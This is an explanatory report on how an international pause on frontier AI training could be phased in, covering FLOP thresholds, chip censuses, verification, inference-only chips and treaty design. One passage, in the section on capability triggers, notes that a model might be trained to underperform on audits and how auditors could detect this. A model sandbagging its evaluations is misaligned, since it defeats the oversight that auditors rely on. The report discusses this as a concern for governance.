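# How an International Pause on AI Training Could Be Phased In, from the First Training Bans to Inference-Only Chips

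## What is a compute pause, and why would it come in stages?

A compute pause is an agreement between governments to stop training more capable artificial intelligence (AI) models by controlling the computing hardware that training needs. "Compute" means processing power. Existing models stay in use. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that developers could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow, and people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today.

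Several research groups published designs for such a pause in 2025 and 2026. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have not adopted one, and Nautilus reported in the autumn of 2026 that both had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Even if they agreed to a pause, no design could take full effect at once. A government can forbid a training run within days, but finding and inspecting the world's AI chips takes months, and designing and mass-producing new chips that can run models but cannot practically train them takes years. A phased pause is an attempt to put these jobs in a workable order.

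### Training, inference and the machines that do both

A frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, consists largely of numbers called weights. It has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Training is the computation that sets or changes these weights. The developer repeatedly passes enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. Later rounds count as training too. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well.

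Inference is running the finished model to get answers, without changing its weights. Training and inference use hardware differently. AI Central's *Cerebras* describes training as multiplication on a vast scale, done in parallel by thousands of processors. In inference, the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and memory speed usually limits how fast it can do so. During training, every chip has to share its results with every other chip before the next step can begin, according to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, so a developer needs tens of thousands of chips that communicate as one system. A group of chips linked this way is called a cluster, and the building that houses, powers and cools it is a data centre. Most of the chips are graphics processors (GPUs), a type that Nvidia first sold for video games.

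Training runs are usually measured by their total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures the speed of the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives two figures of the kind that regulatory proposals cite: 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A cluster running at that speed would take 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours, to perform 10^25 FLOP. At half its nominal speed, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, it would take a little over two days. A good deal of training could therefore take place if a pause left large clusters unmonitored for a few weeks.

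Frontier training runs are far bigger. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. This is an outsider's estimate, but it indicates the scale of training that a pause has to prevent. Because chips differ in power, researchers often count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100.

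### Why hardware, and not ideas or code

Chips are easier to control than model weights or training methods because they are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. Weights can be copied, and a better training method may fit into a few pages. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists two more properties that make compute practical to control: inspectors can measure it, by operations per second, memory or the connections between devices, and only a small number of companies have much of it.

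The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday write in Mint that each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that ASML depends on a single German optics firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step used for frontier AI processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. With so few plants, governments could monitor production and, in the worst case, halt it. According to the same paper, nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such a plant is too large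 and complex.

Fithian doubts that Washington and its allies could impose a pause without Beijing, even though the near-monopolies are mostly in countries friendly to the United States. China has come closest to a complete domestic supply chain, he told Nautilus, though it still needs foreign components and can build only the second-best type of lithography machine. Outsiders could slow a determined China down a lot, but he thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than reaching one by consent.

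Hardware control also leaves a gap for research, because an evader could develop forbidden methods on a small secret cluster and then apply them in larger runs elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes this route and acknowledges that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out progress on unmonitored ones. Screening what models are asked to do would not close this gap either. Inference needs relatively few chips, so screening would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

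As methods improve, a dangerous run requires less hardware. According to the forum post *Is a pause enforceable?*, a pause seems enforceable as long as such a run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and active concealment may raise that limit. Astra's reported 100,000 chips are roughly ten times that limit on a simple count. Governing hardware is therefore an indirect method that works only for a limited time, and its advocates choose it because the alternatives are worse.

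### Three speeds

The legal order is the quickest part of a pause because frontier developers are few and known by name. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that the US government could already require American companies to slow or stop frontier development with essentially no further preparation. But an order alone gives a rival government only a promise. A pause between states that do not trust each other also needs verification, which means checking that each party keeps its promise without relying on its word.

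Verification starts with a chip census, which means finding, counting and registering the AI chips that already exist. *The Closing Window* (2026) rates tracking new chips as considerably easier than tracking those that manufacturers have already sold and distributed. But large data centres are hard to hide, and expensive chips leave sales records and tax filings. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial account by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan. It is a projection, since nobody has tried such a count.

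"Months" is a fair guess for the first pass of a census, with inspectors visiting the biggest sites, but it is too short for the equipment that would let each side continuously monitor what the other's chips are doing. Alexander puts that technology one to two years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a slightly more cautious estimate, that checks on AI development in data centres appear possible "within a few years", given serious effort, though existing hardware would suffice for some simpler agreements. Until the technology is ready, a pause would have to rely on human inspectors and crude restrictions.

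Inference-only chips, designed to run models efficiently but be impractical for training them, are the slowest part of a pause to put in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that their manufacture is one to four years away and rates its feasibility as medium. Some chips already on sale specialise in inference, but owners could probably use several of them for training without much effort, so the design problem is only partly solved. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that the Toronto company Taalas sells a card with the most extreme design, in which one finished model is permanently etched into the silicon. That model has 8 billion weights, a small fraction of a frontier model's.

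These speeds determine the sequence. If governments waited for the new chips before restricting anything, developers would have one to four more years of unrestricted training and might by then have built the models the pause was meant to prevent. If governments issued the order and did nothing more, they would soon have reason to suspect each other. The early measures are quick but weakly verified, and they give governments time to put in place slower measures that need less trust. The later stages also build on the earlier ones, since nobody can retire old chips without knowing where they are.

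The proposals divide the time differently, but the duties they impose fit into three stages. In the first, the initial orders take effect as soon as the pause begins. In the second, the interim period, training-capable chips (those that can practically be used, in large numbers, to train a new frontier model) keep running under supervision. In the third, the substitution period, inference-only chips replace them. The substitution period starts before the interim period ends.

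| Stage | Pace | What it demands | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First orders | Days | Developers stop training above an agreed size and go on serving existing models. Chipmakers declare or hold back new training-capable chips. | Legal power over a small number of companies; penalties, auditors and whistleblowers, because monitoring equipment is not yet in place |
| Interim period | Months to set up, then possibly years | Owners register their training-capable chips and open the sites to inspectors. The chips run inference and other permitted work. | A census that finds nearly all large stocks; access to data centres; monitoring technology that still needs a year or more of work |
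| Substitution period | Years | Factories produce inference-only chips. Owners retire training-capable chips as replacements arrive. | A design that resists conversion to training; enough factory output; a reliable census; lasting control of chip production |

The middle row requires the most work from inspectors. Under *Article VII* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, states would accept supervision through continuous on-site checks of chip use. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, readings of power and network traffic, and repeating declared computations at the inspectorate's own facility.

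### The main proposals

The Compute Pause Button, first published by Al Ramiah and colleagues in June 2025, is the earliest of the main proposals. Its eight authors came together through AI Safety Camp, a research programme; one of them, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, whose page *Building the Pause Button* presents the project. The paper proposes restricting access to compute to prevent training runs large enough to produce models beyond human control. Its tools are technical limits built into chips, tracking of chips and buyers, and legal controls such as export rules and production quotas. The proposal is more a set of tools than a timetable. It does require a sequence of functions (set rules, enforce them, check compliance, revise), but the sequence repeats and has no dates. Most of the tools serve the first orders and the interim period, while the production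 quotas would also be useful later. According to the paper, not all of the mechanisms are ready, least of all those that require changes to the chips.

In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft agreement (Scher and colleagues, cited above). It aims to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because the team expects that nobody could control it and that human extinction could follow. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above a fixed number of FLOP, supervise smaller runs, locate and monitor chips, and restrict some research. The halt would last until superintelligence can be built safely, which could take decades. The draft is most detailed on the duties of the first two stages, and an appendix sets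 out how states could build up to the full agreement step by step. The team argues that the halt has to reach every country. It estimates that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

The AI Futures Project has made two proposals that are easy to confuse. The first, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", appeared in July 2026. A forum thread credits it to Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the group. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capability, which the two countries raise together.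 Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause of frontier research and Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a general slowdown, but it includes both.

The group's second proposal, the August paper on pacing, covers only the United States, though it describes the international version as broadly similar. The first of its four options is a temporary stop to training, enforced for example by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. After that, the government would choose one of two milder regimes. It could reserve fixed shares of each company's compute for outside customers and for published safety research, or it could bar companies from using their newest models to automate AI research. The last option is a legal limit on each company's risk, as estimated by independent assessors. The first option corresponds to the first orders, and the other three are ways to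 supervise training once it restarts. None of the four involves replacing the world's chips.

The hardwired pause covers the stage that the other proposals describe in least detail. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published it as a working paper in early October 2026. Among them are Fithian, the economist Eichengreen and the philosopher Holliday, who summarise the plan in an article in Mint. States would end the production of training-capable chips, allow inference-only chips, and phase out the old stock once the new chips are available in quantity. The researchers want to avoid "overwhelming disruptions to society and national security" while keeping the economic benefits of existing models. They believe the arrangement could hold for a decade or more, but recognise that existing chips need governing in the meantime, which requires the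 earlier stages. They argue that a pause is feasible and probably sustainable, and leave the decision on whether to pause to policymakers.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026 but regards an outright pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) quotes the remark in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and disagrees. He would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the effort is serious, and then negotiate either Plan A or an agreement like the one MIRI proposes.

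These destinations are quite different, though, and the number of stages a pause needs depends on which one is chosen. Under MIRI's proposal and the hardwired pause, the stop would last for decades, or at least for one. The AI Futures Project treats a full stop as a stopgap until supervised training can resume. Inference-only chips would not help in a stopgap of some months, because it would be over before a factory delivered the first of them. In a long pause, the old chips become a danger. The AI Futures Project likens unused computing power to "dry tinder" because, if the agreement collapsed, developers could turn all of it to training at once, and progress might be faster than if there had been no pause. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday give much the same reason for retiring the old chips, which could otherwise fuel a renewed race.

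## What must be in place before the pause begins?

The start of a pause can depend on which states have joined (participation), whether the checks work (readiness), an event such as AI reaching a measured capability, an accident or a calendar date (a trigger), or each side seeing the other stop (reciprocity). The proposals combine these conditions in different ways. Each condition prevents a particular kind of bad start but also gives somebody a way to delay the pause.

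### Which states have to join

All the international proposals need the United States and China to take part. The hardwired pause assumes that both countries want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is pausing. Holliday told Nautilus that the group studied only this case, and he called political willingness possibly the hardest part of the idea. The study can therefore show whether a pause would work once both governments wanted one, but not how they would come to want it.

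According to Astral Codex Ten, China would have two reasons to accept the deal in Plan A. Its leaders would share American worries about speed, social disruption and existential risk, and an enforced tie would improve China's position because it is behind. That tie also makes the deal less attractive to Washington, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own draft. Plan A avoids this problem by assuming that America makes only good choices, while other countries act as they plausibly would.

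The proposals disagree about how much a pause depends on countries other than the two powers. Scher and colleagues think a deal between the two powers without global enforcement would probably last only a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. They expect the two powers to draw in nearly all other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning those that refuse. In Plan A, other countries become observers and share in the benefits, but their participation is not strictly necessary. Both views are compatible with the two powers starting the pause alone, since a couple of years would give them time to recruit others.

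That holds for a ban on training, but halting production of training-capable chips needs more founders, because essential factories and machine makers are in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany. Taiwan's participation is especially awkward, since Beijing claims the island and opposes its joining treaties as a state.

Critics doubt that wide membership is worth much. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that there were five recognised nuclear-armed states when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, and that four more countries have acquired the bomb since. It argues that American security guarantees did more than the treaty to limit the spread. Four new nuclear states in half a century is a fairly modest failure by arms control standards. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, one determined outsider could be too many, so the objection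 is strongest against those who most want a pause.

### Which checks have to work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that physical inspections could begin immediately if states allowed access. Foreign inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Cameras cannot show what the chips are computing, though, and the equipment that could show this still needs the year or two of work described above.

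Friedman thinks even that is optimistic. Plan A seeks declarations and retrofits covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, but in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* he notes that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He adds that verification never removes the need for trust, because the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. Each would also have to believe that the other was not using inspections to spy.

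The verification tools need to be good enough to catch the smallest violation that matters. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that nobody may ever detect a small model trained on a single computer. But to go significantly beyond today's frontier, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world throughout that they were being used for something else, such as lucrative inference. Crude checks might catch cheating on that scale. The three worry more about counting existing chips, and warn that countries might not sustain a pause without a comprehensive enough census.

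If the pause cannot begin until the chip census is finished, training continues for the months the census takes. MIRI's draft instead makes the search for chips a duty under the agreement, so the pause begins before anyone knows how many chips it covers. That is sensible as long as the largest sites are already known. The question hardly arises in Plan A, because the two countries locate the chips and move them to audited data centres after the agreement but years before the pause.

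In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted by the AI Futures Project. The request does not commit anyone to a pause, so an employee who opposes one today could still sign. It also does not define when the tools would be ready or what would then lead governments to use them.

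### What sets it off

Plan A has the most explicit timetable. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises it, Washington and Beijing agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, halt work on stronger models in 2035, and resume it in 2040. The pause therefore starts six years after the agreement, and during the early 2030s the two countries still train stronger models under a shared ceiling. The pause begins whenever AI reaches the level of top human experts, which the scenario puts at 2035. The plan is then to use those expert-level systems, confined to guarded data centres, to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

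Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to halt progress before anyone builds systems that could automate AI research. They cite median forecasts that put this threshold between 2028 and 2033. Plan A's pause would come well after it.

The difference matters because progress may be very uneven between the two levels. Gan models the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. These are scenario inputs, not measurements, but they show the danger of a late capability trigger. A government that waited for clear signs of expert-level AI might have only weeks to act, unless a ceiling already limited the pace, as it does in Plan A.

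Someone would also have to measure the capability. The AI Futures Project suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and adding some private tests that companies cannot prepare for. Auditors would need access to unreleased models. A company might train its model to underperform, but the group thinks auditors could detect this, for instance by training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears.

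An accident can create political will that a test score does not. Holliday told Nautilus that if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure, policymakers' view of what is reasonable might change rapidly. But an accident is hard to define in a treaty. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* propose different thresholds even for a simple duty to warn the other government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that a warning would be due when an autonomous AI agent breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital.

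A calendar date avoids these quarrels, since nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But everyone knows the date in advance, which gives developers a reason to finish their largest training runs before it.

### Who stops first

In the hardwired pause, neither government stops unless it can check the other. Fithian told Nautilus that verification also helps a state that intends to comply, because a government that cannot show its compliance will struggle to find a partner.

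Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two rivals who can sustain an agreement when the monitoring needed to deter secret development costs no more than either of them gains by cooperating. In his worked example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out the agreement from the first day, and the time available to respond to cheating shrinks as computing power grows. Even when monitoring is cheap enough, Gan finds that mutual racing remains a stable outcome, since neither side gains by being the only one to stop. His payoffs are assumptions, but the finding fits the diplomatic problem that good monitoring tools make a pause possible without getting either government to act.

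One solution is for the leading country to move first for a limited time. Holliday thinks an American pause might interest China in joining. The AI Futures Project now suggests starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad, the reverse of the order in its scenario. Under one of its options, Washington would allow companies to take less risk if China regulated similarly and more if China accelerated. An American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

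It is uncertain how long the leader could halt before a rival catches up. MIRI estimates that China would catch up in about six months, as the previous section noted. In Gan's calibration, a rival six months behind needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, because 81% of the rival's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and that source shrinks as the gap closes. Gan fitted the model to the twelve-month figure, which is again a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so the result is not independent evidence of a longer grace period.

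The forum post *AI Breakout Time* bases a more gradual form of reciprocity on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Breakout time is how long a party that decides to cheat would need to reach a dangerous result. If an agreement keeps this time long, each side can respond to the other's cheating before it is too late and doesn't have to rely on the other's intentions. According to the post, the Iran deal broke down for reasons largely unrelated to this mechanism, and China would be an easier counterparty than Iran.

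### Start now or wait for better checks?

The argument for starting at once is that governments may be unable to reverse the harm done by delay. *The Closing Window* lists ways in which states could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. It rates excessive influence by AI companies as reversible, losing track of new chip production as difficult to reverse, and the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse. Delay also weakens any fixed limit on training FLOP, because better methods and data allow more capable models to be trained within it each year. According to the United Nations brief, the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Monitoring equipment may take two years to be ready, and if the trend continued, frontier training runs would by then use sixteen times as much compute.

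Early checks would also be more effective than they sound. The AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties, interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough to verify how American companies divide up their compute, though it would prefer to have auditors inside the companies as well.

The main argument for waiting is that promises are not enough to start a pause if two rival governments will stop only when they can see each other stop. A pause that collapsed amid accusations might also discredit the idea for years. Gan examines two of the AI Futures Project's domestic options, a monthly limit on risk and a ban on using the newest models for AI research. If the leader goes first while its rival keeps racing, both options lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the chance worldwide, because they slow the leader late in the process, when the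 rival can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. The AI Futures Project says that preparation would make a slowdown more effective, with fewer downsides, and that it might be best to skip the complete halt if catastrophic capabilities still seem far off.

An early start is easier to justify for a short, crude pause than for a long one. Inspectors with simple methods have a reasonable chance of noticing a training run of today's size, but a ten-year pause cannot depend on cameras and whistleblowers, because a dangerous run will need less hardware by then. Governments could therefore begin with weak checks if the agreement also set a deadline for stronger ones. The tools for stronger checks take years to build, so the work requested in the July letter has to begin before anyone knows whether a pause will follow.

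### Two rules for bringing a treaty into force

Treaty lawyers write such conditions into an entry-into-force clause, which sets when the treaty becomes legally binding on its parties. Two existing treaties show how much the wording of this clause matters.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under Article 16, it could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven states or regional organisations that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. It did so on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the article allowed. No country consumed close to two-thirds of the chemicals, so several large consumers had to join, but no small consumer could delay the others.

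The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. Under Article XIV, it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Thirty years on, the treaty is still not in force, although its signatories have built most of the monitoring network.

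The natural quota for a compute pause would be a share of the world's AI computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 70% of it, China 15% and all other countries 15%.

| Rule | Could the treaty start without China? | Could it start without the US? | Who could block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven states with two-thirds of compute (the Montreal pattern) | Yes: the US and ten small states would be enough | No: all the others have only 30% | The US |
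| The same, with the quota raised to 90% | No: all the others have only 85% | No | The US, China, or other states with more than 10% between them |
| Ratification by two named states, the US and China | No | No | Either of the two |
| Ratification by every state with at least 1% of compute, listed by name (the test-ban pattern) | No | No | Any state on the list |

If the Montreal rule were copied unchanged, it could thus bind the United States while China stayed outside, which is the unilateral pause that most of the proposals try to avoid. This conclusion does not depend on exact figures. Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. If the other American companies together have at least as much as OpenAI, China has less than a third of the total hardware, and the remaining countries could meet a two-thirds quota without it.

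The share would also be hard to measure. Nobody can calculate it exactly before the census, so negotiators would have to accept estimates, as the negotiators on ozone chemicals did. A fixed base year would soon be out of date. If installed compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the chips counted at the start would make up only a sixteenth of the total two years later. Location is another problem. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Washington tightened its export rules in November 2026 to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in third countries. A quota based on location would credit a data centre in Malaysia to Malaysia, even if a Chinese company rented all of it.

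The treaty's entry-into-force clause would probably work best if it required ratification by the United States and China, since the absence of either would defeat the treaty's purpose, and by a modest number of other states. If the treaty also halted chip production, the clause would need to name the chip-producing states too. A simple quota could be met without China, while a long list of required states could keep the treaty from taking effect, as the list of 44 has done with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

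### Where Washington and Beijing stand

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks, but not to slow development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create the channel at their Washington summit in late September. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that China's foreign ministry described a line of communication for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with talks due in November. The White House calls the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the administration prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the two sides are negotiating over superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

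US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China AI dialogue should let each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The two sides also expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the same report. Triolo told VOA that to set up such warnings, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship will allow.

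Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The most specific commitment appears in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, which reports an interview in which Bessent said the leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. He also insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government with this view is unlikely to stop training first.

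China's public statements are warmer towards joint control. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman described AI dialogue with the US as an "important pathway" and called for the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. MIRI's draft would instead give that role to a council led by Washington and Beijing.

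The two governments are furthest apart on hardware, which a pause would depend on. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced the new export rule, which requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics. Bessent says Chinese buyers are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they may still import because China is trying to build its own supply chain, although he thinks it is many years behind. If China succeeds, a later agreement will have to provide for monitoring two chip industries instead of one. The two presidents were expected to meet next in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

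## What would be ordered first?

On the first day of a pause, governments could issue up to five kinds of order. They could tell developers to stop large training runs and to limit further training of existing models. They could also tell chipmakers to stop making and selling training-capable chips, data-centre owners to stop construction, and researchers to stop certain kinds of research. The proposals combine these orders differently.

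### Stopping large training runs

A ban on large training runs can take effect faster than any other order, because a developer can obey it within hours by stopping the run. Governments also have some experience with compute thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* traces the first one to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. American and European regulators used these thresholds, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, while a pause would use them to forbid training.

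The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets three limits:

- **Strict Threshold, 10^24 FLOP.** States prohibit any training run above it.
- **Strict Post-training Threshold, 10^23 FLOP.** States prohibit any post-training run above it. Post-training is whatever training follows a model's first long run on large datasets.
- **Monitored Threshold, 10^22 FLOP.** Developers must report a larger run in advance and hand over the code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. Smaller runs need no approval.

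The draft counts the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the total by switching to less precise numbers.

To see which training runs these limits would cover, suppose an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that speed. Sixteen H100s then deliver 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. A cluster of 100,000 delivers about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in five months. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra was trained on roughly that many chips for roughly that long, although Astra's chips were probably faster.

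| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^24 | Time to 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 5 months |

A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would reach far below the frontier. That limit is a five-hundredth of the compute in an Astra-sized run, and a company with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit, according to Scher and colleagues. The order would therefore go to dozens of developers, including some that have never built a frontier model.

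MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the team set the limit as low as 10^24 FLOP. The team would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers learn this only after training, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, which the team compares to driving through fog towards a cliff. The team accepts that even this limit is a gamble, because the ban would fail if 10^24 FLOP turned out to be enough with the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts. The limit would also deprive the world of useful models, and the draft includes exemptions for such things as medical technology and self-driving vehicles to reduce this loss.

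A low limit is also harder to enforce. MIRI concedes that 100,000 chips on a run of 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips on a run of 10^24, and that it gave this difference little weight, though it matters a good deal in the first weeks. A run that occupies a huge site for months would show in the building's power use and network traffic, and many employees would know about it, but a company that cheated for seven hours on the same site could pass 10^24 FLOP before any inspector arrived. Governments can make 10^24 the legal limit on the first day, but early checks would mostly catch runs at least 100 times larger.

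Under the draft, the director of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless it is approved by the council led by the United States and China, either of which can veto it.

### Runs under way and later training

A run that is half finished when the pause begins gets no grace period. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, a state that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. The draft also treats any further training of a model created before the agreement as post-training. It does not define when a half-trained model counts as "created", but this makes little difference for the largest runs. If the model counts as created, the developer may add at most 10^23 FLOP, which 100,000 chips use up in 42 minutes. If it does not, the whole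 run counts against the limit of 10^24 FLOP, which it passed on its first day.

A company that stopped a training run would still have the unfinished weights and could resume training from them if the pause collapsed.

Without the limit on later training, a company could obey the ban on new models and keep improving an old one through reinforcement learning. The limit applies to frontier companies and to anyone with a copy of an openly released model. Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from using these copies but can prevent large modifications.

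This order has larger gaps than the ban on new runs. MIRI acknowledges that researchers understand the link between FLOP and capability much less well for post-training than for the first long run. Better prompting can also make a model more useful without changing its weights, so the limit does not cover it. The draft also limits each "run" without defining where one ends and the next begins, so a developer could try to split a large modification into many small ones, each below the 10^22 FLOP at which inspectors become involved. To prevent this, negotiators would probably have to limit the total FLOP used to modify each model.

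Breaches would also be hard to spot, since a large cluster can do the forbidden amount of training in less than an hour. One sign would be an unexplained improvement in a model that a company already sells. Otherwise, governments would depend on employees who report violations and on auditors inside the company.

### Is a limit of sixteen chips too low?

A FLOP limit needs a matching limit on unsupervised hardware, or developers could exceed it undetected. The MIRI draft sets the hardware limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Larger clusters would have to be in declared and monitored facilities.

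One reader of the draft objected that this was too strict. The reader calculated that sixteen H100s running at half their nominal speed would need almost 2,000 years to match a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and added that frontier runs had not yet caused a catastrophe. The reader thought a limit would be safe enough if an unmonitored cluster needed about 50 years to reach the frontier. With an allowance for a tenfold improvement in methods, that standard gave a limit of about 64 chips.

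MIRI's team replied that the cluster limit has to fit the training ban at 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the frontier. The team also assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. At half the nominal 8-bit speed, sixteen H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. A run that long would be unprecedented, and someone might notice it.

The reply is right but incomplete. On MIRI's assumptions, 64 chips would exceed the legal limit in six months, so anyone who wants to allow them must also argue for a higher limit on training. The reader's allowance for better methods also looks small. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, and at that rate a tenfold improvement takes about two years.

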